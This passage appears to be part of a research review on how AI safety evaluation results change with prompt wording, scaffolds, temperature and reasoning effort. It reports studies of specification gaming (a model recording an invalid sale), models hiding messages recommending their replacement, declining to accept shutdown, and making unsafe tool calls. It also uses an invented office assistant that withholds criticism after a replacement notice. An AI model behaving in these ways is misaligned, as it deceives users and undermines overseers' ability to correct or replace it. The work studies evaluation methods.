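| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% |

The sentence had little effect by itself. When all three earlier actions were safe, no model chose an unsafe step in more than 8% of scenarios, even with the sentence present. For GPT-5.5, a harmful history alone produced no unsafe choices, and the sentence with a safe history produced them in at most 3% of scenarios, but together they produced them in 96%. The sentence is therefore an effect modifier for the history, which has no measurable effect on GPT-5.5 without the sentence and an effect of more than 90 percentage points with it. A researcher who varied the history only in the prompt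 without the sentence would have correctly concluded that GPT-5.5 ignores bad precedents in that prompt, but the conclusion would not hold once the sentence was added.

The amount of harmful history needed also differed between models. With the sentence present, one harmful action raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 4% to 100%, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or below after one and reached 76% after two.

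This is the section's best evidence for direct measurement, because nobody could have predicted these interactions from a test that left the sentence out. A company might add such a sentence to keep its style consistent, without thinking of it as relevant to safety. Testing a cheaper model from the same family would not have revealed the danger either, since GPT-5.4 nano's behaviour barely changed. That reverses the usual pattern for paraphrases. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews studies in which larger models were generally more robust to rewording, though still sensitive to it. Rodríguez Salgado suggests that the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt, which makes large models better at long tasks, also makes them better at continuing a harmful pattern.

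However, the added sentence is an instruction that changes what the prompt asks for, so in Dong and colleagues' terms it arguably belongs to x. The result fits the earlier evidence that instructions are among the most consistent causes of behaviour, and it does not show that models are sensitive to presentation. The rate of unsafe choices rose in all 17 models, although GPT-5.4 nano's increase from 4 to 7 scenarios could easily be chance.

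The size of the effect was less stable than its direction, even within the study. When Rodríguez Salgado changed which label each option carried, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate without the sentence fell from 76% to 47%, while its rate with the sentence stayed at 100%. The measured effect therefore more than doubled, from 24 to 53 percentage points. In the separate experiment that varied the number of harmful actions, Claude Opus 4.7 made unsafe choices in about 70% of scenarios after three harmful actions, compared with 91% in the main test.

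Each rate comes from a single answer per scenario, and Rodríguez Salgado wrote the scenarios and graded the options without a second rater. The models only had to name a next step, and they did so with reasoning turned off wherever the provider allowed it. Reasoning might weaken the effect, as it does for gambles, or strengthen it, as it does in the ultimatum game.

### Why wording changes the response

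In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of this sensitivity in attention heads, the model components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The output of some heads, translated into words, describes the current task, with words such as "opposite" when the prompt asks for an antonym. On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt stated the task as an instruction or illustrated it with examples.

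Wordings that led to correct answers activated more of the shared heads, and activated them more strongly. Yang and colleagues took the heads' average activity from successful prompts, amplified it and inserted it into failing ones, which corrected some of the wrong answers. In these cases the model had the right mechanism, but the wording had not activated it enough to outweigh competing associations.

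*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) reports that, in four Llama and Qwen models, the heads with the most influence on the answer barely overlapped with the heads that represent a concept in the same way across formats. The influential heads mixed the concept with the format of the prompt. In one test, the researchers took the signal for "antonym" from French prompts and added it to an English one. The signal from the influential heads pushed Llama 3.1 70B towards French words, while the signal from the format-independent heads still favoured English antonyms. The format-independent heads could also steer the model's answers, but more weakly.

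Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, followed pairs of prompts with the same meaning through the layers of several small models. The distance between the two prompts' internal states grew from layer to layer, although Liu and Chu expected a robust model to reduce it. In nine of the 11 models, the template around a question explained more of the variation in next-token scores than the question did. Forcing the two internal states to match at a chosen layer reduced the sensitivity, which is unsurprising because later layers then start from more similar states.

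A model may not use a single mechanism for every wording of a task. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), five phrasings of one counting instruction led Llama-3.2-3B to answer 14, 8 or the correct 10. Two phrasings produced the same intermediate value at a late layer but different answers.

If wording mainly changes how strongly shared components respond, as Yang and colleagues found, a causal graph could keep the same causes after a rewording even when the sizes of their effects change. If the influential components are instead tied to a format, a cause found in one format might have no effect in another. The experiments used simple tasks such as finding antonyms and answering multiple-choice questions, so it is still unclear which of these happens when a model reads that its company plans to replace it.

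## Does an effect survive a change of scaffold?

Changing the scaffold can alter which text reaches the model, how many times the software calls it and which output counts as the answer, even when the model and the user's question stay the same. Most safety benchmarks call the model once per question, but products often call it many times, so evaluators need to know whether benchmark results carry over to products.

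### What four scaffolds do to one question

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) sent the same benchmark questions through four setups. An invented example helps show how the setups differ. In a short passage, Ana and Boris both apply for a loan. The question is who has missed payments before, and the options are Ana, Boris and "not enough information".

In a direct call, the software sends the passage, question and options in one message, and the model picks an option.

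In ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, the model writes down a thought, can use a tool, reads any result and continues, for up to five rounds. Gringras supplied a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search limited to the prompt. The models used a tool in only about a quarter of runs. The other runs amounted to a single call to the model with an instruction to reason first.

In the multi-agent scaffold, one agent answers and a second agent, using the same model, criticises the answer, with instructions to look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false statements. The first agent may then revise its answer once.

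In the last scaffold, map-reduce, one call breaks the question into sub-questions. Separate calls, the workers, each answer one sub-question without seeing the original question. A final call receives the original question, its options and the workers' answers, and chooses an option. So a worker might be asked which applicant seems more likely to have missed payments, with no sign that "not enough information" is an acceptable answer.

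### What happened to the average scores

Gringras tested the February 2026 versions of six models on 2,617 questions from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias with questions like the one about the loan. TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. A combination of XSTest and OR-Bench checks whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones that sound alarming. In the sycophancy benchmark, a person describes their views and then asks for an opinion, and the "safe" answer does not simply agree.

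Gringras registered the hypotheses, the main tests and an equivalence margin before collecting data, and published a list of later changes. One change was to add the sycophancy questions, because the original set turned out to test factual knowledge about AI. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. The table shows how many percentage points the share of safe answers changed compared with a direct call.

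| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Task-splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four pooled | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The rows for single benchmarks include only questions that a model answered in both setups, so they differ slightly from some of the other figures below.

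The pooled results for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold both fell within the registered margin of two points either way, so Gringras calls them equivalent to direct calls. Task-splitting lowered the share of safe answers from 75.9% to 68.6%, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14 questions.

A scaffold can change scores on individual benchmarks even when the pooled score meets the standard for equivalence. The multi-agent scaffold lost only 0.8 points overall, but it lost more than seven on BBQ and gained four on TruthfulQA. Only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark met the two-point standard. A different mix of benchmarks would have produced a different average.

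The loss on BBQ came from questions that the passage answers, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. Accuracy rose slightly on questions where the passage gives too little information. A critic that looks for bias seems to push models towards answering "not enough information" even when the passage gives the answer.

Gringras tested this by keeping a chain of four calls fixed and changing only the review instructions. With minimal instructions, BBQ accuracy stayed within four points of a direct call in all six models. With aggressive instructions to check for bias, it fell in every model, by 2.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and 22 in Mistral Large 2. Aggressive checks for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in every model, by between 0.4 and 18.7 points. Gringras did not apply the registered significance tests to these results, and the smallest changes could be due to chance. Still,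 each effect had the same direction in all six models but varied in size, as with the instructions in earlier experiments.

### Where the answer options went

To find out why task-splitting did so much damage, Gringras recorded the text that reached each call in a sample of runs. Markers for answer options appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in 0 of 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. Almost all the workers had therefore answered an open question, and the final call had to match their answers to options the workers had not seen.

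Gringras then put the options back into every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them, and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five models.

| Model | Safe answers of 200, direct | Task-splitting | Task-splitting with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
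| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Opus lost 32 safe answers after splitting and regained 29 when the options were restored. This is good evidence that missing options caused much of the loss in some models, though the added note may have helped too. Missing options cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.2 recovered less than half its loss and Llama 4 recovered none.

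Two other comparisons support the same explanation. Asking models to reason at length without splitting the question changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, so longer reasoning does not explain the drop. When DeepSeek answered 50 BBQ questions through a map-reduce chain from LangChain, a popular software library, its accuracy fell by 4 points, compared with 28 under Gringras's version. The workers in LangChain's chain saw the original question. "Map-reduce" is therefore too vague to name a cause, because two map-reduce scaffolds can give the model different text.

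A causal claim about the office assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose the replacement notice raises the rate at which the model withholds criticism by 15 points when the model reads both messages in one call, and has no effect otherwise. If a scaffold shows the model a 40-message inbox in random batches of ten, the two messages fall in the same batch with probability 9/39, or 23%. The expected effect drops to 0.23 × 15, about 3.5 points, although the model has not changed. An evaluator who knew how the scaffold divides the inbox could have predicted this drop with the reweighting formula.

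### Why the answer format changes the score

Task-splitting turns multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, so Gringras also measured the effect of the format change alone by having five models answer 220 questions in both formats.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
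| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |

These are measurement effects, because the same trained model produced both scores and its underlying tendencies had not changed. The model had to recognise the best of several options in one format and compose an answer in the other. Gringras also scored the formats differently, using software to read the chosen letter in the first and a language model, with separate instructions for each benchmark, to judge the written answer in the second. The gaps combine the effects of task and scoring, which the experiment cannot separate.

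Which model looks safest can depend on the format. GPT-5.2 gave the most non-sycophantic answers in multiple choice (57%, against 42% for Opus), but Opus gave the most in the open format (75%, against 60%).

The format gaps do not, however, explain why splitting tasks lowers scores. Models scored higher on open-ended versions of BBQ and TruthfulQA, yet splitting lowered their scores on both. The more likely cause is that the workers answer an open-ended question while the final call must choose a letter. Dividing the work did no harm on average when every worker saw the whole question. When Gringras gave the full question to three workers and merged their answers, the models got 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice questions right, the same number as in direct calls.

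### Averages that cancel

On the sycophancy questions, the average share of non-sycophantic answers rose by 0.4 points with task-splitting, which is well within chance. The results for individual models were very different.

| Model | Direct | Task-splitting | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
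| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

With about 500 questions per model, changes of 17 and 19 points are far too large to be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro is missing because a different version of Gemini had answered its sycophancy questions.

Gringras also reports that scaffold type explains only 0.5% of the variance in whether answers were safe. This does not imply that scaffolds hardly matter, as a simpler invented case shows.

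| | Direct | Task-splitting | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 40% | −20 |
| Model B | 40% | 60% | +20 |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The scaffold alone explains none of the variance, because both scaffolds have the same average rate. The reversal appears in the interaction between model and scaffold. Each rate is 10 points from the overall average, so the interaction's variance is 0.1² = 0.01. The total variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a 50% rate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the interaction explains only 4%. The other 96% is variation between individual answers within each combination of model and scaffold. Changing the scaffold can therefore move every model's rate by 20 points and still account for very little of the variance.

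Gringras's estimate that the scaffold explains 0.5% of the variance follows almost directly from the pooled rates of 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%, whose variance is about 0.0009 out of a total of about 0.19. By the same method, the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%, roughly 33 times as much. That larger share mostly reflects how strict the benchmarks are, since direct calls gave safe answers to 91% of BBQ questions but only 34% of sycophancy questions. The comparison is not evidence that an evaluator can ignore the scaffold.

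Effects also cancel out between questions. On the factual questions about AI, splitting changed whether the answer was correct in 31% of cases but lowered average accuracy by only 0.8 points.

Gringras offers a tentative explanation for the reversal on sycophancy. When a model splits the task, its sub-questions sometimes repeat the person's politics, values or opinions. Opus repeated these details for 50% of questions and Llama 4 for 26%. Opus gave non-sycophantic answers to 46% of questions when it left the details out and to 19% when it repeated them. For Llama 4 the figures were 36% and 12%. On this account, splitting helps Llama 4 by hiding the person's views from the workers, and harms Opus by drawing attention to them.

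Gringras found this pattern after seeing the data and did not control which details the models repeated. DeepSeek repeated them most often, for 58% of questions, but its score fell by only 4.2 points. Removing the details from Opus's sub-questions would be a much better test.

### What a reliability of 0.251 means

Gringras also asked whether one overall safety score could rank models reliably across scaffolds and benchmarks. The generalizability coefficient, G, answers this with

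G = V / (V + E),

where V is the variance in scores due to lasting differences between models, and E is the variance that arises because models rank differently under different scaffolds and benchmarks. A value of 1 would mean that another selection of scaffolds and benchmarks should give the same ranking, and 0 that the ranking carries no such information.

Gringras estimates G at 0.251, with V at about 0.0007, which implies that E is about 0.002. The corresponding standard deviations are about 2.6 points for lasting differences between models and 4.5 points for variation due to the choice of tests.

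The 95% confidence interval for G runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the overall score could be nearly useless or very reliable. The interval is this wide because the calculation treats models as the sample, and only five had complete data. Having sixty thousand answers does little to narrow it. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58, and using the data from before the exclusions lowers it to 0. The largest part of the noise in the score comes from models ranking differently on different benchmarks, not under different scaffolds. The estimate is therefore a reason not to base a release decision on one overall score, but it is weak evidence of how well results transfer between scaffolds.

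### A tested model helped build the test

Gringras built the evaluation software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test, so small choices about prompts and answer extraction could favour Opus. All models used the same prompts and scoring code. Excluding Opus shrinks the pooled effect of task-splitting from −7.3 to −5.6 points, but the effect remains clear and the differences between models remain. It also leaves the small losses from ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold no longer statistically significant.

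Gringras argues that a bias towards Opus should have helped it under every scaffold, but task-splitting lowered its score by 15.5 points overall, the largest loss of any model. This only partly answers the concern, because software that suited Opus best in direct calls would exaggerate its loss under the other scaffolds. An earlier Claude model also wrote the sycophancy questions. Some of the loss came from answer format, because on the multiple-choice benchmarks the scoring software could not read 5.7% of Opus's answers after splitting and counted them as unsafe. Excluding them reduces its loss on those benchmarks from 14.7 to 10.7 points. Someone should repeat the study with software built by other means before relying on the exact figures for Opus.

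The scaffolds were simple, without web search or long-term memory, and three of the four benchmarks were multiple choice, the format most vulnerable to losing answer options. The study measured how scaffolds change the rate of a behaviour, but did not test whether a factor such as a threat keeps its effect when the scaffold changes.

### Refusing in words and acting with tools

Giving a model tools that act on the world is a larger change than any of these. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, first as plain chat and then with tools such as one that changes a student's grade. Of the requests a model had refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call. Command R's low figure does not show better judgement, because it used a tool for only 11% of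 harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

The prompts with tools also named the tools and asked the model to use them, so Gupta and colleagues cannot separate the effect of having tools from that of the new wording. Their comparison of system prompts is more informative about transfer. Adding safety reminders reduced these failures in all five models, but the reduction was proportionally larger in Gemma 3 27B (from 25% to 3%) than in Qwen3-14B (from 63% to 39%). Encouraging tool use increased failures in two models and reduced them in three.

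*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found a similar dependence in six more capable models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the system prompt moved the share of runs without a forbidden tool call by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and 57 in the most sensitive. Some models made the forbidden call and then refused in their written reply, so a test that checks only the reply would record those runs as safe.

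### Three models under four system prompts

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) tested three models under four system prompts, which it calls "scaffolds" although the surrounding software did not change. One prompt was a plain control. The other three told the model to clarify the request first, to propose a plan and wait for approval, or to state its confidence and assumptions so the user could check the answer.

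Two raters scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user check it. They did not know which prompt had produced the answer. The table shows the average scores for requests that left out important details.

| Model | Control | Clarify | Plan | Help check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

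The instruction to help with checking raised Claude's score to the maximum in all 12 of its answers but did not change GPT-4o's average. Llama 4 Scout's score was highest with no special instruction, though the differences between its scores under different instructions were not statistically significant.

Each average is based on only 12 of the experiment's 180 answers. The raters also tightened their definitions after a first round and rescored everything. Claude's increase is too large for either problem to explain, but the instruction asked for almost exactly what the raters were counting, so the increase mainly shows that Claude followed the instruction.

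GPT-4o's result is less convincing. Vishwarupe and colleagues show an illustrative conversation outside the experiment in which GPT-4o responds to the same kind of instruction with a confidence level, its assumptions and ways to check the answer. They score this response as 2. GPT-4o can evidently follow the instruction in some configurations, so its flat scores may be due to the particular requests or the way the experiment delivered the system prompt, rather than a general tendency to ignore instructions to help users check its work.

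## Does an effect survive a change of sampling settings?

Two teams can give the same model the same text through the same scaffold and still measure different effects because they sample or score its answers differently. They may use different temperatures, such as 0 and 1, differ in whether they score single answers or the best of ten, or let the model reason for different lengths of time.

### What temperature does to an effect

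A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. If only two tokens are in contention and the first one's score is higher by d, temperature T gives it the probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)).

If a model chooses between two tokens and the first has a logit d higher than the second, the log-odds of the first are d/T at temperature T. A factor that adds k to d therefore adds k/T to the log-odds, which gives an odds ratio of exp(k/T). For k = 1, the odds ratio is about 2.7 at temperature 1 and 7.4 at temperature 0.5, and it grows without limit as T approaches 0.

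Suppose the office assistant chooses between a token that withholds the criticism and one that forwards it, and the replacement notice adds 1 to d, the withholding token's score minus the forwarding token's. Without the notice, the two options are almost level in one inbox (d = −0.5), and forwarding is well ahead in another (d = −2). The table shows the chance of withholding without and then with the notice.

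| Temperature | Inbox with d = −0.5 | Inbox with d = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% → 62% | 12% → 27% |
| 0.5 | 27% → 73% | 2% → 12% |
| Approaching 0 | 0% → 100% | 0% → 0% |

The notice changes the scores by the same amount throughout this table. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, which exaggerates the notice's effect in the first inbox and hides it in the second. A team that tested only the second inbox at temperature 0 would conclude that the notice has no effect on withholding, but for a customer using temperature 1, the notice would more than double the rate of withholding.

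Testing many inboxes doesn't fully solve the problem. With equal numbers of these two inboxes, the notice adds an average of 20 percentage points at temperature 1 and 50 at temperature 0. But in this simple case, the effect is easy to convert between positive temperatures, because an odds ratio of R at temperature 1 becomes R^(1/T) at temperature T.

### Why longer answers break the rule

Most actions take many tokens, and temperature acts on each token in turn. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) shows that this differs from applying the temperature to whole answers. In its example, the possible two-token answers are "ab", "ba" and "bb", with relative weights of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.25. The most likely answer is "ab", but "b" is the more likely first token (0.50 against 0.40) because two answers begin with it.

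A temperature of 0.5 squares the weights of the first tokens, giving 0.25 for "b" and 0.16 for "a", so the share of "ab" falls from 44% to 39%. Squaring the weights of whole answers would instead have raised it to 56%. At temperature 0, the software never produces "ab".

For similar reasons, temperature can reverse an effect when a model has several ways of doing the same thing. Suppose the assistant can withhold the criticism by archiving or deleting it. At temperature 1, it archives the criticism in 55% of runs without the notice and forwards it in 45%. With the notice, it archives the criticism in 30% of runs, deletes it in 30% and forwards it in 40%, so the notice raises withholding from 55% to 60%. At temperature 0, the assistant always archives the criticism without the notice and always forwards it with the notice, so the notice lowers withholding from 100% to 0%.

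When a model reasons at length, each sentence it writes changes the scores of later tokens. The value of d at the moment of decision therefore varies from run to run, and temperature affects which values occur. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), which uses a language model to estimate market shares, warns that temperature can bias the average response in this way. This makes the conversion formula unreliable for such models, so evaluators should measure the effect at the temperature the customer will use.

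### Steady averages, unsteady answers

In many tests, temperature hardly changes the average result. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions in four open-weight models, with everything else fixed. The rate of complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points in any model, and the models' ranking stayed the same. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) found that temperature made essentially no difference to two Gemma 4 models on engineering tasks, although gpt-oss-20b did better at higher temperatures when it reasoned first.

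An average can stay steady while results on individual questions move in opposite directions. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four open models. Almost every question followed one of two curves. Either the model always solved it at temperature 0 and did worse as the temperature rose, or the model never solved it at temperature 0, improved up to some best temperature and then got worse. Many questions of the second kind were easy, and a little randomness was enough to move the model off a wrong answer. These easy questions resemble the inbox with d = −0.5, where the options are almost level.

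Whether a model refuses a harmful request can also depend on the random seed. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds at each. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. At temperature 1, the label changed with the seed for between 13% and 24% of prompts, depending on the model. Labels were least stable for requests for copyrighted text and most stable for requests about self-harm.

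Compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, so more randomness did not mean more compliance. Larsen suggests that some answers at that temperature may have been too incoherent to be useful. A researcher who counted only compliance might therefore conclude that a higher temperature makes models safer.

### Why answers vary at temperature 0

Larsen found that 5% to 12% of prompts received different labels even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. The judge caused at least 9 of the 81 changes for one model, but the models' own answers can also differ.

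The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A model's scores depend on a huge number of such sums, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. After that, the two answers continue from different text.

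*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the order of the sums changes. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects how the hardware divides up the sums, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The company asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company made the order of the sums independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical, although generation was slower.

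A larger batch does not necessarily change a model's output more. In a single illustrative test, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that one prompt's answer differed from the original starting at the 58th token in a batch of eight, but matched it in batches of 32 and 128.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much this affects accuracy by running four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy did not vary. The competition has only 30 questions, so 9 points is fewer than three questions. On a 500-question benchmark, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. The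 two models without reasoning training varied by less than 2 points on AIME. Reasoning models write longer answers, and their two most likely next tokens often have nearly equal probabilities, so rounding has more chances to change the result.

Temperature 0 therefore doesn't guarantee repeatable experiments. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), which had models assess the quality of written requirements, also found substantial variation between runs at temperature 0. If researchers run all their control cases at night and all their threat cases during busy hours, server load will also differ between the conditions. Alternating the two conditions would prevent this.

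### How to count repeated answers

Researchers who ask a model the same question many times must decide how many correct answers count as a pass. Suppose that with one prompt, the model answers half the questions correctly every time and the other half correctly 40% of the time, while with a second prompt it answers every question correctly 95% of the time. If a pass requires 100 correct answers out of 100, the model passes half the questions with the first prompt and almost none with the second. If a pass requires a majority, it still passes half with the first prompt but passes all of them with the second.

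Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this problem in *Prompting Science Report 1*. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 198 graduate-level science questions at temperature 0, asking each question 100 times under each of four prompts. The "formatted" prompt included instructions on how to write the answer, which the "unformatted" prompt left out. The other two began with "Please" or "I order you to". The table shows the differences between prompts in the share of questions passed, in percentage points.

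| Comparison | All 100 correct | At least 90 | At least 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, formatted minus unformatted | +8.6 | +5.6 | +1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, formatted minus unformatted | +12.1 | +10.1 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, "I order" minus "Please" | +1.5 | +0.5 | −6.6 |

Formatting clearly helped both models by the strictest standard but made no significant difference by the majority standard. It seems to have made correct answers more consistent without producing many new ones. For GPT-4o-mini, "Please" was significantly better than "I order" only by the majority standard.

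On individual questions, switching between "Please" and "I order" changed GPT-4o's accuracy by as much as 61 points in one direction and 63 in the other, but the differences mostly averaged out. Meincke and colleagues picked out the largest differences among 198 questions, but even so, chance alone would rarely produce 60-point gaps in 100 independent runs. However, the runs may not have been independent at temperature 0. If rounding caused much of the variation and the team sent the two prompts at different times, server load could have contributed to the gaps.

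Meincke and colleagues also report that GPT-4o was not significantly better than random guessing by the strictest standard. This is misleading because they compared GPT-4o's pass rate of about 30% with the 25% that a guesser would get right on a single attempt. A guesser would almost never get the same question right 100 times in a row. Both models' scores are now mainly of historical interest because newer models have long since overtaken them, but the choice of threshold matters for any model.

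Researchers also often use pass@K, which counts a question as solved if at least one of K attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving the question is 1 − (1 − p)^K. The same formula gives the chance that a model misbehaves at least once in K runs. In the invented example below, the replacement notice raises the chance of withholding the criticism from 2% to 8% per run.

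| What counts as withholding | Without the notice | With the notice | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single run | 2% | 8% | 6 |
| At least one run in 10 | 18% | 57% | 38 |
| At least one run in 100 | 87% | Almost 100% | 13 |
| Most of 100 runs | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 0 |

The model behaves identically in all four rows, yet the measured effect ranges from zero to 38 points. Teams can avoid this ambiguity by publishing the rate for each prompt, so readers can calculate any of these measures. Orly and colleagues found that the best temperature depends on the number of attempts, K, so the best setting for one attempt may not be the best for a hundred.

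### What a few hundred clean runs can rule out

If a behaviour has probability p in each independent run, the chance of never seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, if the behaviour never appears. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this limit is close to 3/n, which gives the figure of about 3% stated earlier for 100 clean runs. After 300 clean runs, the limit is still 1%, or 10,000 cases in a million tasks.

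The bound assumes that the runs are independent and use the same prompts and settings as deployment. Repeating one prompt 300 times at temperature 0 provides little more evidence than running it once. In the inbox with d = −2, the assistant would never withhold the criticism at temperature 0 but would do so in 12% of runs at temperature 1.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes estimating the probability that each test query elicits a behaviour, then using the riskiest queries to forecast how the danger grows with the scale of deployment. These probabilities provide more information than a count of zero occurrences in testing. However, the forecast depends on future queries resembling the test queries, and changing the sampling settings can change the probabilities it is based on.

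### Reasoning effort

Users of many recent commercial models can no longer choose the temperature. Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many companies' models. *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that the company's reasoning models generally accept no sampling parameters. Users can still choose the reasoning effort, which OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes as guiding how much a model thinks during a task.

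In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) studied how reasoning effort affects specification gaming, in which a model scores well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. In one of their eight environments, a model can reach its sales target by recording an invalid sale. They considered that more reasoning might make models reconsider if they game the rules on impulse, but might increase gaming if it is deliberate.

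All six models gamed the rules more often on average at high effort than at low effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. But every model had at least one environment where more effort reduced gaming. In the sales environment, more effort reduced gaming in the Claude models and increased it in o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two Claude models also had their highest or joint-highest average rates with reasoning switched off, so their gaming did not simply rise with effort.

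Most of these results are rates of gaming, but two environments measure the effect of a particular factor. In one, an email assistant sees a message recommending that the user replace either that assistant or a different one, and the score is the difference between how often it hides each version of the message. This setup is similar to the office experiment. However, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues record any negative difference as zero, so their score cannot show whether more effort reverses the effect.

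What models say about being shut down can also change with reasoning effort. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. With more reasoning, the share of answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for o3, and stayed at about 71% for DeepSeek R1. But Gema and colleagues focused on this task because its trends were clear, and most of their other safety tasks showed flat or noisy results. A stated preference also may not predict what a model would do as an agent.

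More reasoning sometimes makes models safer. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), the model has to piece together a harmful request from information in a long text. Greater reasoning effort improved GPT-oss-120b's safety score at every text length, apparently by helping it recognise the harmful purpose. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), GPT-5-mini played an impostor who must secretly eliminate other players. High reasoning effort cut its win rate from 58% to 21% because the model kept waiting for a moment without witnesses, though it played only 24 games at that setting. Reasoning therefore made it a worse deceiver if measured by wins, but possibly a better one if measured by caution.

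More reasoning may give a model more chances to notice what matters in a situation, such as a loophole, a hidden harmful purpose or a witness. This could explain these results, though none of the studies tests it directly. If it is right, the effect of reasoning effort should depend on the task, and an evaluator can't assume that a test at one effort level shows the worst case for the others.

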